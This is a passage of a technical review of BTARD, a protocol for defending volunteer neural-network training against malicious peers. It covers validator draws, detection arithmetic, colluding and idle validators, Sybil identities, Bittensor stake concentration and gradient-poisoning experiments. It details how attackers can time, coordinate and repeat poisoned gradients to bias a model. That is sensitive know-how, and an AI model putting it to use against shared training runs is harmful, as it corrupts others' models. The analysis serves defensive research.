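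Deadlines cause another difficulty, because a broadcast eventually reaches every honest peer but may not reach them all in time. An attacker could reveal its string so late that some peers receive it before the deadline and others after. The first group would accept the result, while the second would ban the attacker and start again. A working system would need a way for peers to agree on which messages were late.

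Secret sharing would remove the need to punish peers for going silent. Each peer would split its string into encrypted shares, one for every other peer, so that any eight of the sixteen could reconstruct it. If a peer went silent, the nine honest peers could recover its string and finish the draw, while seven attackers would have too few shares to recover an honest peer's string early. Bonneau warns that such protocols are complex and that their communication grows with n². But BTARD's peers already broadcast n hashes each at every step, so sending n shares each should not change how its communication grows with n.

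Another approach is to make the result slow to calculate. Participants send their strings without hashing them first, then run them through a calculation whose steps must be done in sequence. An attacker can't learn the result until it is too late to change its string. This works even when most participants are dishonest, and Bonneau reports a proof that such delays are necessary in that case. In *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions*, Ball, Christ and colleagues (2026) say they have closed the gap between that requirement and the assumptions behind existing protocols. This extra protection would add little to BTARD, since a dishonest majority could defeat its other defences anyway.

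### Random numbers from outside the run

Peers could take random numbers from a public beacon, a service that publishes them on a schedule, instead of generating their own. Raikwar and Gligoroski's *SoK* (2022), a survey of such systems, lists four requirements: nobody should be able to predict the next number, bias it or prevent it from appearing, and anyone should be able to verify it.

One beacon, drand, has run since 2019. When Bonneau described it in March 2025, it had twenty nodes operated by universities and companies and produced 256 random bits every thirty seconds. At least eleven nodes must jointly sign each output. The signature depends on a key they share, and nobody can steer the output by withholding a contribution. But eleven colluding nodes could calculate every future output, and the beacon would stop if ten went offline.

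With drand, a volunteer losing its connection could not disrupt the draw, but peers would have to trust that fewer than eleven operators would collude with the attackers. If a training step takes five seconds, six steps pass between drand's outputs, so an attacker could do more damage before the peers chose a validator. The peers would also need to agree that all the gradient hashes arrived before the beacon published its number. When they make their own draw, honest peers can wait for the hashes before revealing their strings.

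A verifiable random function lets the owner of a secret key turn an input into a random-looking output and prove that the output is correct. Nobody else can predict the output, and the owner can't try different answers because each combination of key and input has only one valid output. The Algorand blockchain uses such a function to produce the seeds from which it selects leaders and committees.

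Crynux's *Verifiable Secret Sampling* describes a similar system for choosing which AI computing tasks to check. An application submits a disguised task identifier to a blockchain, then receives a random seed. It applies its secret key to the seed to determine whether the task needs validation. The machines doing the work can't tell, because they don't have the key. In volunteer training, peers could use their own keys to find out whether they were validators, but an attacker chosen as a validator could hide that fact.

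Blockchains can also supply randomness themselves. The hash of a new block looks random, but whoever assembles the block may be able to rearrange its contents until the hash is favorable. Ethereum instead updates a running random value with a contribution from each block. As eth2book's *Part 2* explains, the value stays the same if nobody produces a block in a time slot. The last producer before a draw can therefore choose between two results by publishing or withholding its block, and someone who controls the last two slots can choose among four. Withholding a block forfeits its reward, but Bonneau cites work by Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) showing that it can still be profitable.

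Nous Research's training network, Psyche, uses a program on the Solana blockchain to coordinate its runs. According to the company's *Democratizing AI*, this coordinator provides the random seed that determines each participant's training data and the randomness for choosing witnesses, who confirm that other participants are active and have shared their results. A participant's crash doesn't affect the random numbers, so Psyche doesn't need to treat it as possible cheating. If enough participants report that a machine has stopped responding, the coordinator removes it and the network repeats the training on that machine's data.

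Psyche's design also has participants recompute each other's results to catch malicious behavior. Nous Research says that it has a theoretical model for this but that a practical implementation "is still an open problem." Its description of the network does not explain where the coordinator gets its random numbers or whether participants must commit to their results before learning who will recompute them.

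## How many validators are needed

Because nobody can predict the draw, every wrong gradient has some chance of being caught, and that chance depends on the number of validators, m. Gorbunov and colleagues left m as a setting and mostly used one or two validators among sixteen peers. More validators catch attackers sooner, but each one skips a gradient to do its check, so fewer peers train the model.

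The figures below for detection, bans and damage are idealized calculations, not measurements, and don't come from Gorbunov and colleagues' paper. They assume that honest validators always do their checks and never make mistakes, that dishonest ones never accuse an ally, and that peers leave only when the others ban them.

### The chance of catching one wrong gradient

At each step, the draw picks 2m different peers, half of them as validators and half as targets. A given attacker becomes a target with probability m/n. Its validator is equally likely to be any of the other n − 1 peers, of whom h are honest. The chance that a wrong gradient leads to a ban is therefore

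p = (m/n) · h/(n − 1)

With sixteen peers, seven attackers and one validator, the probability that an honest validator checks a given attacker is p = 1/16 × 9/15 = 3.75%. It would be 6.25% if every possible validator were honest, but six of the other fifteen peers are also attackers.

If the group never changed, an attacker would send 1/p, or about 27, wrong gradients on average, including the one that is caught. It could usually send one more while the validator was still checking. The number would vary widely by chance: validators would catch half of attackers by their nineteenth wrong gradient, but about 2% would send a hundred without being caught.

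Gorbunov and colleagues say in their proofs that p is at least m/n. This bound ignores the attackers among the validators, so it is too high at the start of a run. In the sixteen-peer example, it gives 16 wrong gradients per attacker instead of 27. The error matters less in the proofs, which assume that attackers are at most about a tenth of the peers. The true p is then at most about 10% below m/n, which doesn't affect how the results scale.

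The draw needs 2m different peers, so m can't exceed n/2. Even with eight validators checking the other eight peers, p is only 30%, and an attacker sends about three wrong gradients before a ban. BTARD therefore can't catch every cheat at the first attempt, whatever the value of m. An attacker whose errors stay within the tolerance for differences between graphics cards won't be caught at all, however many validators there are.

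### Cheating less often

A cautious attacker might cheat at only a fraction a of the steps. The chance of a ban at each step falls to a·p, so the attacker lasts 1/(a·p) steps on average. It cheats at a fraction a of those steps, which comes to

a · 1/(a·p) = 1/p

wrong gradients, the same as before. In the sixteen-peer example, an attacker that cheats at every step lasts about 27 steps, and one that cheats at every tenth step lasts about 267. Both send about 27 wrong gradients.

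An attacker that cheats rarely enough may reach the end of the run without being caught, but it sends even fewer wrong gradients than one that cheats more often. For example, an attacker that cheats once every thousand steps in a 25,000-step run has a 38% chance of getting all 25 wrong gradients through, and it sends about 16 on average.

Attackers can still gain by timing their attacks. A wrong gradient moves the weights further when the learning rate is high, and one sent near the end leaves less time for training to repair the damage. At the last step, all seven attackers could cheat at once, because a ban would no longer affect them. Many training runs lower the learning rate towards zero as they finish, as Gorbunov and colleagues did in their image-classification experiments, and this weakens late attacks.

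### Banning the whole group

Now suppose all seven attackers cheat at every step. With one validator, the peers can ban at most one attacker per step. When b attackers and nine honest peers remain, the chance that a step exposes an attacker is

b · 9 / (n(n − 1)), where n = b + 9

This is 26% at the start, so the first ban takes about 3.8 steps. The last attacker has no allies left to cover for it, but it is only one of ten possible targets, so finding it takes ten steps on average. Adding up the seven waits gives

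3.8 + 3.9 + 4.0 + 4.3 + 4.9 + 6.1 + 10.0 ≈ 37 steps

with a standard deviation of about 14. (In the actual experiments, bans were usually complete within 150 steps.) The same calculation for other groups gives the following figures, where m stays constant as the group shrinks:

| Peers | Attackers | Validators | Chance of catching one wrong gradient | Wrong gradients per attacker if the group did not change | Steps to ban all attackers |
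|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 1 | 3.75% | 27 | 37 |
| 16 | 7 | 2 | 7.5% | 13 | 18 |
| 64 | 31 | 1 | 0.8% | 122 | 205 |
| 64 | 31 | 4 | 3.3% | 31 | 51 |
| 64 | 6 | 4 | 5.8% | 17 | 38 |

With six attackers instead of 31, the process takes only a quarter less time, because much of it is spent finding the last few. Finding the last of the six takes about 15 of the 38 steps.

Each ban leaves the remaining attackers with fewer allies among the possible validators and makes the draw more likely to pick them as targets. The seven attackers in the first row therefore send about 124 wrong gradients in total, or 18 each instead of 27. They would send the same total if they took turns, each starting to cheat once the previous one was banned, but over 124 steps instead of 37.

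### How far the attackers can push the model

By Gorbunov and colleagues' limit, each attacker can shift the result of CenteredClip by up to τ/n per step. Multiplying this by the expected number of wrong gradients gives the total shift from one attacker:

(τ/n) · n(n − 1)/(m·h) = τ(n − 1)/(m·h) ≈ τ/(m(1 − δ))

In the sixteen-peer example, each attacker can shift the averaged gradient by a total of about 1.7τ if the group doesn't change. Allowing for the shrinking group, all seven attackers together can shift it by about 9.3τ. These totals assume that all the shifts are in the same direction, and they don't include the scaling by the learning rate. If the aggregators run CenteredClip until it converges, each attacker can shift the result by τ/h per step instead of τ/n, and the total for all seven rises to 13.8τ.

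For a group in which attackers make up a fixed fraction δ, the approximate total is

b · τ/(m(1 − δ)) = τ · δ / ((m/n)(1 − δ))

The number of peers appears only in the validation share, m/n. If a run grows from 16 peers to 64 and still has one validator, attackers can do about four times as much damage. Accounting for the shrinking group, 31 attackers among 64 peers could shift the gradient by about 45τ with one validator and 11τ with four. The 11τ shift is close to the 9.3τ for 16 peers, which have the same validation share and a slightly smaller fraction of attackers.

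A larger group also cuts the gradient into more parts, which gives attackers more parts to tamper with. But if the noise is spread evenly over the weights, each part contains less of it, so the peers can use a smaller τ, which cancels out the effect of having more parts.

In the earlier hundred-peer example, twenty patient attackers shifted the sum of the updates by −80 over 400 steps of plain averaging. With six validators per step, they would shift it by only about −3.7 before the last of them was banned, and training could continue without them.

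To limit each attacker to an average of G wrong gradients, the peers need roughly

m = n(n − 1)/(h·G)

validators. With 31 attackers among 64 peers, a limit of ten wrong gradients takes 13 validators, or a fifth of the group. Peers don't know h in advance, so they have to choose m for the largest number of attackers they want to be able to withstand.

### Validators in BTARD's convergence bounds

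Gorbunov and colleagues prove upper bounds on how many steps BTARD needs to reach a given accuracy. For a neural network, whose loss can have many valleys, they measure accuracy by the length of the true gradient, which is zero where the loss is flat. To bring the expected squared length down to ε² at a randomly chosen step of the run, BTARD needs at most on the order of

LΔ₀/ε² + LΔ₀σ²/(nε⁴) + (attackers' term)

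steps. L limits how quickly the gradient can change as the weights move, Δ₀ is the gap between the starting loss and a lower limit on the loss, and σ² is the variance of the noise in one peer's gradient. The first two terms also apply to ordinary parallel training with no attackers. The third depends on m and on whether the honest peers know how many attackers are cheating at each step:

| Type of loss | Attackers' term if the number cheating is known | Attackers' term if it is unknown |
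|---|---|---|
| Any smooth loss | nδσ²/(mε²) | n²δσ²/(mε²) |
| Convex (no false valleys) | n√δ·σR₀/(mε) | n²δσR₀/(mε) |
| Strongly convex (one sharply curved valley) | n√δ·σ/(m√(με)) | n²δσ/(m√(με)) |

In the last two rows, ε is the remaining gap between the loss and its minimum, R₀ is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and μ measures the curvature of the loss. Doubling the number of validators halves every entry.

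The first row follows from the same reasoning as the idealized arithmetic. An attacker can cheat about n/m times before its ban, so b attackers send about bn/m wrong gradients. If the peers know how many attackers are cheating, they can choose τ so that each wrong gradient adds a squared error on the order of σ²/n. The total is then

(bn/m) · (σ²/n) = bσ²/m = nδσ²/m

For the average over K steps to be at most ε², K has to be at least on the order of nδσ²/(mε²).

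If the peers don't know the number, the proof uses a plain average, with only Verification 3 to limit the damage. A single attacker can then add an error on the order of σ² at every step where it cheats, and others who join in can't raise that limit. This makes the total n times larger. The harm now depends on how many steps contain any cheating, which gives attackers a reason to take turns. In the sixteen-peer example, taking turns raises the number of such steps from 37 to 124.

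The two results differ on whether a constant validation share is enough for larger groups. A constant share keeps the attackers' term from growing when the number of cheating attackers is known, as in the calculation with τ, but the term still grows in proportion to n when that number is unknown. The proofs therefore support a constant share only when the number is known, which Gorbunov and colleagues consider unrealistic.

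Both results show that the attackers' effect becomes small relative to ordinary noise when training aims for high accuracy. For a smooth loss, the attackers' term grows as 1/ε², while the noise term grows as 1/ε⁴. High accuracy requires a small learning rate, which reduces the effect of each wrong gradient without letting attackers send more of them. Without bans, attackers can keep cheating for as long as training lasts. In Karimireddy and colleagues' bound for CenteredClip with running averages, the attackers' term is δσ²/ε⁴, so it never becomes small compared with the noise.

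Very large gradient noise weakens this advantage. For the version of BTARD with extra gradient clipping, the proved number of steps on a convex loss is on the order of

(1 + n²δ/m²)/ε²

when the noise has a finite variance and the number of cheating attackers is known. The attackers now multiply the whole bound, however small ε is. On the other hand, extra validators help more, because doubling m can cut the number of steps to as little as a quarter.

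A project can't use any of these formulas to choose its number of validators, because they leave out large constants. With the constants from the proofs put back, attackers add at most about 92,000 · bσ²/(mK) to the average squared gradient over K steps when the number cheating is known, and about 335 · nbσ²/(mK) when it is unknown. So for fewer than about 276 peers, the bound for the harder, unknown case is the tighter one. Even that bound is very cautious. With a hundred peers, of which nine are attackers and six are validators, it would take about five million steps to guarantee that the attackers' contribution was below σ²/100, which is roughly the noise in an honest average.

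The proofs also require b to be at most a tenth of n − m, and m to be at most (n − 2b)/2. With sixteen peers and one validator, these limits allow at most one attacker, so the proofs don't cover the group with seven attackers.

### Spot-checking when bad results can be discarded

Checks achieve more when the master can discard a cheat's earlier results. In *Volunteer Computing*, Sarmenta (2001) calculates how much more they achieve in spot-checking, where the master checks a random fraction q of each volunteer's tasks and can discard any result from the current batch.

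A wrong result survives only if the saboteur gets through the whole batch. Someone who receives w tasks and cheats on a fraction a of them does so with probability (1 − q·a)ʷ. With a 10% chance of a check and 100 tasks, a saboteur who cheats every time has about a 1 in 40,000 chance. Patience pays here, unlike in BTARD. The saboteur does best by planning about 1/q wrong results, or ten in this example, but will often lose them all. On average, at most 1/(q·e), or about 3.7, make it into the final results, where e ≈ 2.718. Sarmenta shows that the fraction of wrong final results is below

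δ/(1 − δ) · 1/(q·w·e)

If 20% of the volunteers are saboteurs, the limit is 0.9%, and the checks add about 11% to the work. In BTARD, the same 10% chance of detection would let an attacker make an average of ten lasting changes to the model.

The calculation depends on the blacklist. If saboteurs leave and return under new names after every l tasks, the limit rises to about δ/(q·l). With l = 10, the limit is 20%, no better than with no checks.

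Sarmenta also suggests basing the amount of checking on each volunteer's record. The master estimates the probability that a result is correct from how many volunteers returned it and how many checks those volunteers have passed, and it keeps assigning the task until the estimate is high enough. In simulations with 200 volunteers, 20% of them saboteurs, this method needed about three times the original work to reduce errors to one in a million. By extrapolation, voting alone would have needed more than 32 times the original work. BTARD could also use records and check newer peers more often. But an attacker could then behave well until its checks became rare, which can't happen under a uniform draw because a peer's record doesn't affect its chance of being checked.

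### Checking everybody at random steps

*Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) applies random checks to training itself. As in Sarmenta's system, a trusted master runs the process. In most steps, it averages the workers' gradients without checking them. With probability q, it checks the entire step before updating the weights, by having b + 1 workers calculate each gradient. At least one of them is honest, so the copies can all agree only if they are correct. If they disagree, the master assigns another b workers to that gradient, takes the majority answer and removes everyone who gave a different one. The name "reactive redundancy" refers to these extra copies, which the master requests only after it detects a fault.

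A worker that independently cheats with probability a at each step goes undetected for t steps with probability at most (1 − q·a)ᵗ. As in Sarmenta's spot-checks, which give the same formula, the expected number of wrong gradients per attacker is 1/q, however often it cheats. But Sarmenta's master corrects the wrong result that exposes the attacker, whereas BTARD has already applied the wrong gradient by the time it catches the attacker.

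Gupta and Vaidya define efficiency as the number of gradients used in updates divided by the number that workers calculate. They show that its expected value is at least

1 − q · 2b/(2b + 1)

With seven attackers and checks at 10% of steps, the average efficiency per step is 91%. This overstates the efficiency of the whole run, because it gives checked and unchecked steps equal weight even though checked steps take more computation. In 100 steps, ten would need eight copies of every gradient even if no check found a fault. The workers would do 170 steps' work for 100 steps of training, so they would use only 59% of the gradients they computed.

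BTARD computes only one extra copy of each gradient it checks, because the other peers repeat the work only after an accusation. With sixteen peers and one validator, it checks one gradient for every fifteen it uses. With the same amount of extra work, and enough copies to allow for seven attackers, Gupta and Vaidya's master could check only one step in 105. Each attacker would then send about 105 wrong gradients on average before being caught, compared with 27 in BTARD, although a check would catch all seven if they cheated at the same step. The master would do much better if it recomputed the gradients itself, as Gupta and Vaidya also suggest. It could then check one step in fifteen, and no dishonest validator could cover for another attacker.

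The master can also change q as training progresses. Gupta and Vaidya have it choose the value that minimizes

(1 − λ)(1 − efficiency)² + λ(chance of a wrong update)²

with λ = 1 − e^(−loss). When the loss is high, λ is close to 1 and the rule puts correct updates first. As the loss approaches zero, saving work becomes more important. If seven attackers cheat at every step, the rule checks about 88% of steps at a loss of 2 and 11% at a loss of 0.1. This depends heavily on the scale of the loss. If a language model's loss levelled off at 2, the master would go on checking nearly nine steps in ten for the rest of the run.

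The master also has to guess how often attackers cheat, and under the rule it checks less if it expects them to cheat rarely. At a loss of 2, if each of the seven attackers cheats at 1% of steps, the rule lowers q from 88% to about 3%. An attacker sends 1/q wrong gradients on average, however often it cheats, so each one could then send about 31 instead of just over one.

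## Colluding validators, idle validators and new identities

The detection figures above assume that honest validators always do their checks and that banned attackers stay away. Among anonymous volunteers, however, a validator can approve a gradient without computing anything, either to protect an ally or to save effort, and a banned attacker can return under a new identity.

### Attackers who approve their allies

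A BTARD validator reports only mismatches. If the random draw assigns one attacker to validate another, the validator reports nothing, and the other peers treat this as approval. Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge that neither attacker is penalized. No other check would reveal the attack, because validators check only the step just finished and no two check the same peer.

The random draw limits the damage, because attackers can't save their false gradients for steps when an ally is on duty. The table shows how much they gain from covering for each other in a run with sixteen peers and one validator, if the group doesn't change:

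| Attackers | Chance that an attacker's validator is an ally | Wrong gradients per attacker | Wrong gradients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 13% | 18 | 55 |
| 5 | 27% | 22 | 109 |
| 7 | 40% | 27 | 187 |

The total number of wrong gradients rises faster than the number of attackers, because each additional attacker both sends wrong gradients and covers for the others when it serves as a validator. If attackers make up a fraction δ of a large group, the chance that an attacker's validator is also an attacker is close to δ. Each attacker therefore sends about 1/(1 − δ) times as many wrong gradients as it would if every validator were honest, or twice as many when δ = 1/2.

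Validators can still detect attackers when more than half of the peers are attackers. With 60% attackers, honest validators would still check 40% of the targets drawn. Other parts of BTARD, such as its rule for removing a peer without proof, fail once attackers pass one half.

Giving two validators the same target would make it harder for attackers to cover for each other. With seven attackers among sixteen peers, the chance that both of an attacker's validators are allies is one in seven, compared with two in five for a single validator. But the pair would then check one target instead of two. They would catch a given wrong gradient 5.4% of the time if they shared a target and 7.5% if they worked separately, so BTARD's one-to-one pairing is more effective against collusion for the same amount of work.

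### Validators who skip the work

An honest volunteer might skip its checks to save electricity. With one validator among sixteen peers, each peer has to validate at one step in sixteen, so skipping saves it about 6% of its computing, but it hurts the run more than that. If three of the nine honest peers never check anything, they contribute no more to detection than dishonest validators do. The chance of catching a wrong gradient then falls from 3.75% to 2.5%, and each attacker sends about 40 wrong gradients by the time it is caught, instead of 27.

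In the check that Gorbunov and colleagues describe, a validator sends no gradient of its own and publishes nothing when the hashes match. Other peers therefore can't tell a validator that found a match from one that never checked. Yet they list failure to validate among the violations that everyone can see, and say that honest peers can ban the offender immediately.

The version of BTARD that admits newcomers requires validators to add the hash they recalculated to their own public records. But the target published its hash before the draw, so an idle validator can copy it. The copy is identical to the result of real work unless the target cheated, and even then the other peers would discover the error only by recomputing the same gradient.

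One possible fix, which BTARD doesn't include, is for the validator to hash the recomputed gradient together with its own identifier. An idle validator could then no longer pass off the target's public hash as its own result. An honest target already has the gradient and could check the answer, so an idle validator would risk exposure whenever it drew one. This would work only if the two machines got identical results, and it wouldn't stop allies from covering for each other, since a dishonest target wouldn't report a false answer.

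### The verifier's dilemma

Checking seems less worthwhile when more of the other participants are honest. If a check costs 1 unit and the project pays 100 units for each wrong result found, checking is profitable only when more than 1% of results are wrong. Below that rate, validators who care about their costs stop checking, which makes cheating safe again.

Truebit, a blockchain company, traces the verifier's dilemma to a 2015 paper by its founder, Jason Teutsch, and three colleagues, who argued that participants in Ethereum may have no incentive to verify blocks they didn't create. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) blame the dilemma for a July 2015 split in the Bitcoin blockchain that temporarily disrupted the network.

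Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, describe tasks in which one answer is much more likely than the others, so a selfish worker can submit it without doing the work and claim the reward. A validator asked whether a gradient is correct has a task of this kind, because the answer is nearly always yes.

### Planting errors for validators to find

*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposed a way to test workers who search a large range of inputs for rare results. The project secretly picks a few inputs from the range and calculates their outputs. It gives the worker only these outputs, mixed in with the real task, and asks for the inputs that produce them. If the project picks ten inputs, a worker who searches half the range has a 50% chance of finding each one and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding them all. The project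 has to vary how many it picks, or a worker could stop after finding the last one. The method also requires a function that is hard to invert.

A project could test validators in a similar way by planting wrong results, although recomputing a gradient isn't a search. Truebit's system for outsourcing calculations from Ethereum does this. Teutsch and Reitwießner first consider two simpler incentives. Paying for every check attracts people but gives them no reason to check properly. Paying only for errors works only if people expect to find some. Truebit therefore occasionally forces a worker to submit a wrong answer, which it pays for, and would penalize a correct one.

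Whoever finds a forced error wins a prize. According to *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019), the money comes from a jackpot fund that takes part of every task's fee. If one task in a thousand contains a forced error and a check costs 1 unit, the prize must exceed 1,000 units for checking to be profitable when nobody cheats.

Large prizes can encourage cheating. A worker could tell a friend that its error was forced, and the friend could collect the prize without checking anything. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of forced errors Truebit's "Achilles' heel". A verifier might also pose as several people to claim several shares. To discourage this, Truebit halves the total prize for each additional verifier before dividing it equally. With a prize of 1,000, a lone verifier would get 500 in total by posing as two people and 250 by posing as three.

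Forced errors are hard to add to BTARD. A planted false gradient would enter the average before anyone checked it, and the peers would ban whoever sent it. Planting errors only in gradients that the peers leave out of the average would protect the average, but someone would still have to decide in secret when to plant them, and a volunteer run has no trusted master to do that.

### Hidden answers and stakes

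Validators can also have a reason to work when there are no errors to find. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) describes a protocol for networks that run AI models for paying users. It picks a worker at random to do a calculation and, with probability p, one or more validators to repeat it. None of them can see the others' results until all have finished. If the results match, the protocol pays everyone. If they differ, an arbitration process decides which nodes were wrong, and those nodes lose a deposit called a stake.

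This addresses the verifier's dilemma because a validator gets paid for matching an honest worker, whether or not there is an error. A validator that makes up an answer won't match, so it loses its stake even if nobody else has cheated.

Suppose there is one validator, the calculation costs 1 unit, the payment is 2 and the stake is 48. The worker's payoffs are:

| Worker's choice | No check, or an ally checks | An honest validator checks |
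|---|---|---|
| Do the calculation | 1 | 1 |
| Make up an answer | 2 | −48 |

If an honest validator checks with probability c, cheating pays 2 − 50c on average. This is worse than the honest payoff of 1 when c is above 2%. If the worker's allies control 40% of the nodes, only 60% of checks are honest, so the protocol has to check more than 3.3% of calculations. Zhang and Wang's general condition is

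p > C / ((1 − r)(R + S))

where C is the cost of the calculation, R the payment, S the stake and r the fraction of nodes that collude. When it holds, they prove, honest work is the only stable strategy for participants who want to maximize their profits. Without the stake, the protocol in this example would have to check 83% of calculations.

The condition assumes that a peer cheats only to avoid the work, but a saboteur may gain more. Suppose a false gradient is worth 10 units to an attacker because it damages a competitor's model. The attacker keeps this benefit even when caught, since BTARD doesn't reverse updates. The probability of a check would have to rise from 3.3% to about 37% to make the attack unprofitable.

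To use this scheme, BTARD would have to hide its targets' hashes from validators, and many volunteers would be unwilling to put up money. BTARD's only penalty is a ban, so it has to make new identities hard to create.

### Earning a place in the run

The basic version of BTARD never admits new peers, so a banned attacker can't return. For open runs, Gorbunov and colleagues suggest a reputation system. They call it a heuristic, and their convergence proofs don't cover it.

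A newcomer starts with an empty public record. It computes gradients from assigned batches like everyone else and adds a signed hash of each one to its record, but the other peers leave its gradients out of the average, and it can't aggregate or validate. The random draw occasionally selects it as a target, and a validator checks its latest gradient. After T approvals, it becomes a full peer. It must still report a hash at every step, and the others ban it if one is missing or wrong.

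The draw picks a given peer about once every n/m steps, and a fraction 1 − δ of the validators are honest. Getting T gradients past honest validators therefore takes an average of

T · n / (m(1 − δ)) steps

With T = 20, sixteen peers, one validator and seven attackers, this is

20 × 16 / (9/16) ≈ 570 steps

The attacker has to compute correct gradients all that time. If it then sends about 27 wrong ones before the next ban, it spends less than 5% of its time attacking.

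However, the formula counts only honest checks. The peers can't tell which validators are honest, so they have to count every approval, including silent approvals from the newcomer's allies. Under the rule as Gorbunov and colleagues describe it, the newcomer would reach 20 approvals after about 320 steps, having passed only about 11 honest checks. The peers would need to set T to about 36 for the newcomer to pass 20 honest checks.

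Gorbunov and colleagues recommend making T large enough for the model to recover from one attack and make some progress before the attackers can return. They say a wait of 10% of the training time is more than three times the longest recovery in their main experiments, where nearly half the peers were attackers. In a run of 25,000 steps, that wait is 2,500 steps, which requires a T of about 88 by their formula. When about a fifth of the peers were attackers, they found a wait of 1% was enough.

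### One machine, two identities

Attackers can create new identities before they are banned. In a Sybil attack, one person runs many identities at once to outnumber the honest participants. The admission rule requires every identity to produce its own gradients, so running many takes a lot of compute.

Suppose an attacker has one machine, which can compute one gradient per step, and uses it for two identities, A and B. At each step, it computes A's gradient with probability s and B's with probability 1 − s. The other identity publishes a random hash. The attacker can't save its work for the steps that matter, because the draw comes after the hashes. If both identities face T honest checks, the expected number that survive is

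sᵀ + (1 − s)ᵀ

With T = 20, the expected number of identities is about 0.000002 if the attacker splits the machine equally and 0.12 if it spends 90% of its effort on A. Supporting one identity all the time gives exactly 1, so splitting the machine is a bad strategy. This holds only if T is greater than 1, because after a single check the two probabilities would add up to 1 whatever the split.

Silent approvals also weaken this protection. If seven of the sixteen validators approve anything and T counts all approvals, an equal split gives about 0.003 identities. That is still far worse for the attacker than supporting one identity, but it is more than a thousand times the figure from the formula.

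The rule limits attackers by their computing power. Someone with ten machines can honestly earn ten places, and a machine twice as fast as the run requires can earn two. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore assume that attackers have less than half of the total computing power. They also assume that nobody can reuse old gradients or compute new ones with less work.

### Temporary majorities and repeated attacks

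Gorbunov and colleagues point out that an attacker that divides one machine equally among k identities could get them all trusted by chance, with probability k^(−Tk). For two identities and T = 20, this is about one in a trillion. But the attacker can start again at every step, and even a brief majority could let it ban honest peers. They propose raising T until the probability is negligible.

Attackers can also skip validation and use the time they save to run extra identities. In the 64-peer run with 31 attackers and four validators, an average of about two validators at each step are attackers, and the computing power they save could support nearly two more identities. The attackers would then almost match the 33 honest peers in number. Gorbunov and colleagues conclude that the attackers' share of computing power must be below one half by some margin, which they expect to be small.

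Attackers could also flood the run with newcomers to keep validators busy. BTARD therefore considers at most half as many newcomers as there are trusted peers, and the rest wait in a queue. With sixteen trusted peers, the limit is eight. If all 24 are equally likely to be chosen for checking, each trusted peer is checked only two-thirds as often as before, so attackers among them last about 50% longer unless the run adds validators.

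Raising T also makes joining harder for honest volunteers. With T = 20, one validator among sixteen peers and five seconds per step, a newcomer spends about 27 minutes computing some 320 gradients that don't improve the model. This would be tolerable once, but a volunteer who turns off a computer overnight misses a hash and has to start again. The rule suits machines that run continuously much better than the idle home computers that volunteer projects often use.

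Whatever the value of T, attackers can keep returning under new identities, provided they compute the same number of honest gradients each time. Gorbunov and colleagues accept that they can't remove the resulting bias by increasing τ, as they do in their proofs for a fixed group, because that approach depends on attackers eventually running out of peers. An open run has to keep the clipping in place, and they rely on experiments with a constant τ to argue that models can still train well.

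### When votes follow money

Bittensor is a network that pays participants for AI work in separate markets called subnets. In each subnet, scorers (which Bittensor calls validators) rate the work of other participants, and the network weights each rating by how much of its currency, TAO, the scorer has put up as stake. If a rating exceeds the highest level that scorers with at least half the stake support, the network lowers it to that level. Creating extra identities doesn't help a scorer, because splitting a stake among ten wallets leaves the total unchanged. But a group with most of the stake can decide the ratings.

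Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured stake concentration in all 64 active subnets, using daily records of 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a 51% majority.

These figures include many wallets that do the work but don't rate it. Stake was less concentrated among scorers alone, with the top 1% holding about 66% in the median subnet. One person can also own several wallets, so the number of wallets may overstate the number of people. The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the current distribution may differ.

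Rewards also followed stake more closely than performance. For the participants who do the work, Lui and Sun report correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 between reward and stake, but only 0.1 to 0.3 between reward and the trust score, their measure of performance.

Lui and Sun propose making a takeover harder by ignoring any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile. When they applied this cap to the historical data, the share of wallets needed for a majority in the median subnet rose from 1–2% to about 20%. This calculation is based on the existing wallets, but under a cap a large holder could split its stake among many new wallets, each below the limit, and recover its voting power.

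## What happened when BTARD was attacked in experiments

Gorbunov and colleagues tested BTARD by running the attackers themselves, first against an image classifier and then against a language model. Both models were small even by the standards of 2022, when they published the results.

### Seven attackers and an image classifier

Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. Sixteen peers each processed eight pictures per step. In normal training, the same settings reach 93.5% accuracy on pictures the network hasn't seen.

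Seven of the sixteen peers were attackers. They behaved honestly for the first 1,000 steps, then all attacked at every step until the others banned them. When the draw made an attacker a validator, it never accused anyone. There were six types of attack:

| Attack | What each attacker sends |
|---|---|
| Sign flipping | 1,000 times the opposite of its true gradient |
| Random direction | A huge vector in a random direction that all the attackers share |
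| Label flipping | The gradient for false labels, with category 9 − l in place of category l |
| Delayed gradient | Its true gradient from 1,000 steps earlier |
| Inner product manipulation (IPM) | The honest peers' average gradient times −0.1 or −0.6 |
| A Little Is Enough (ALIE) | A vector within the normal spread, which the attackers choose together to shift the median |

On their conference poster, Gorbunov and colleagues count seven kinds, probably because they treat the two strengths of IPM as separate attacks.

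Under a plain average, these attacks would differ enormously in strength. If the honest peers' average gradient is g, sign flipping turns the update into about

(9g − 7,000g)/16 ≈ −437g

whereas the stronger version of IPM gives

(9g − 7 × 0.6g)/16 = 0.3g

which is too short but still points the right way. Clipping removes most of the advantage of sending a huge vector. Gorbunov and colleagues point out that peers could have spotted the huge vectors by their length alone. They left out that check to see how well the clipping worked.

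The experiments used two clipping radii. With τ = 10, CenteredClip shortened almost none of the honest vectors, and with τ = 1 it shortened almost half. Every experiment was run five times, and accuracy was tracked for at least 2,000 steps after the last ban.

### One attack needed a second validator

When nobody attacked, BTARD with strong clipping had a final accuracy 0.6 percentage points below that of ordinary all-reduce after 25,000 steps. With weak clipping, BTARD was 0.1 points above ordinary all-reduce. So the defence had little effect on accuracy, at least on this task.

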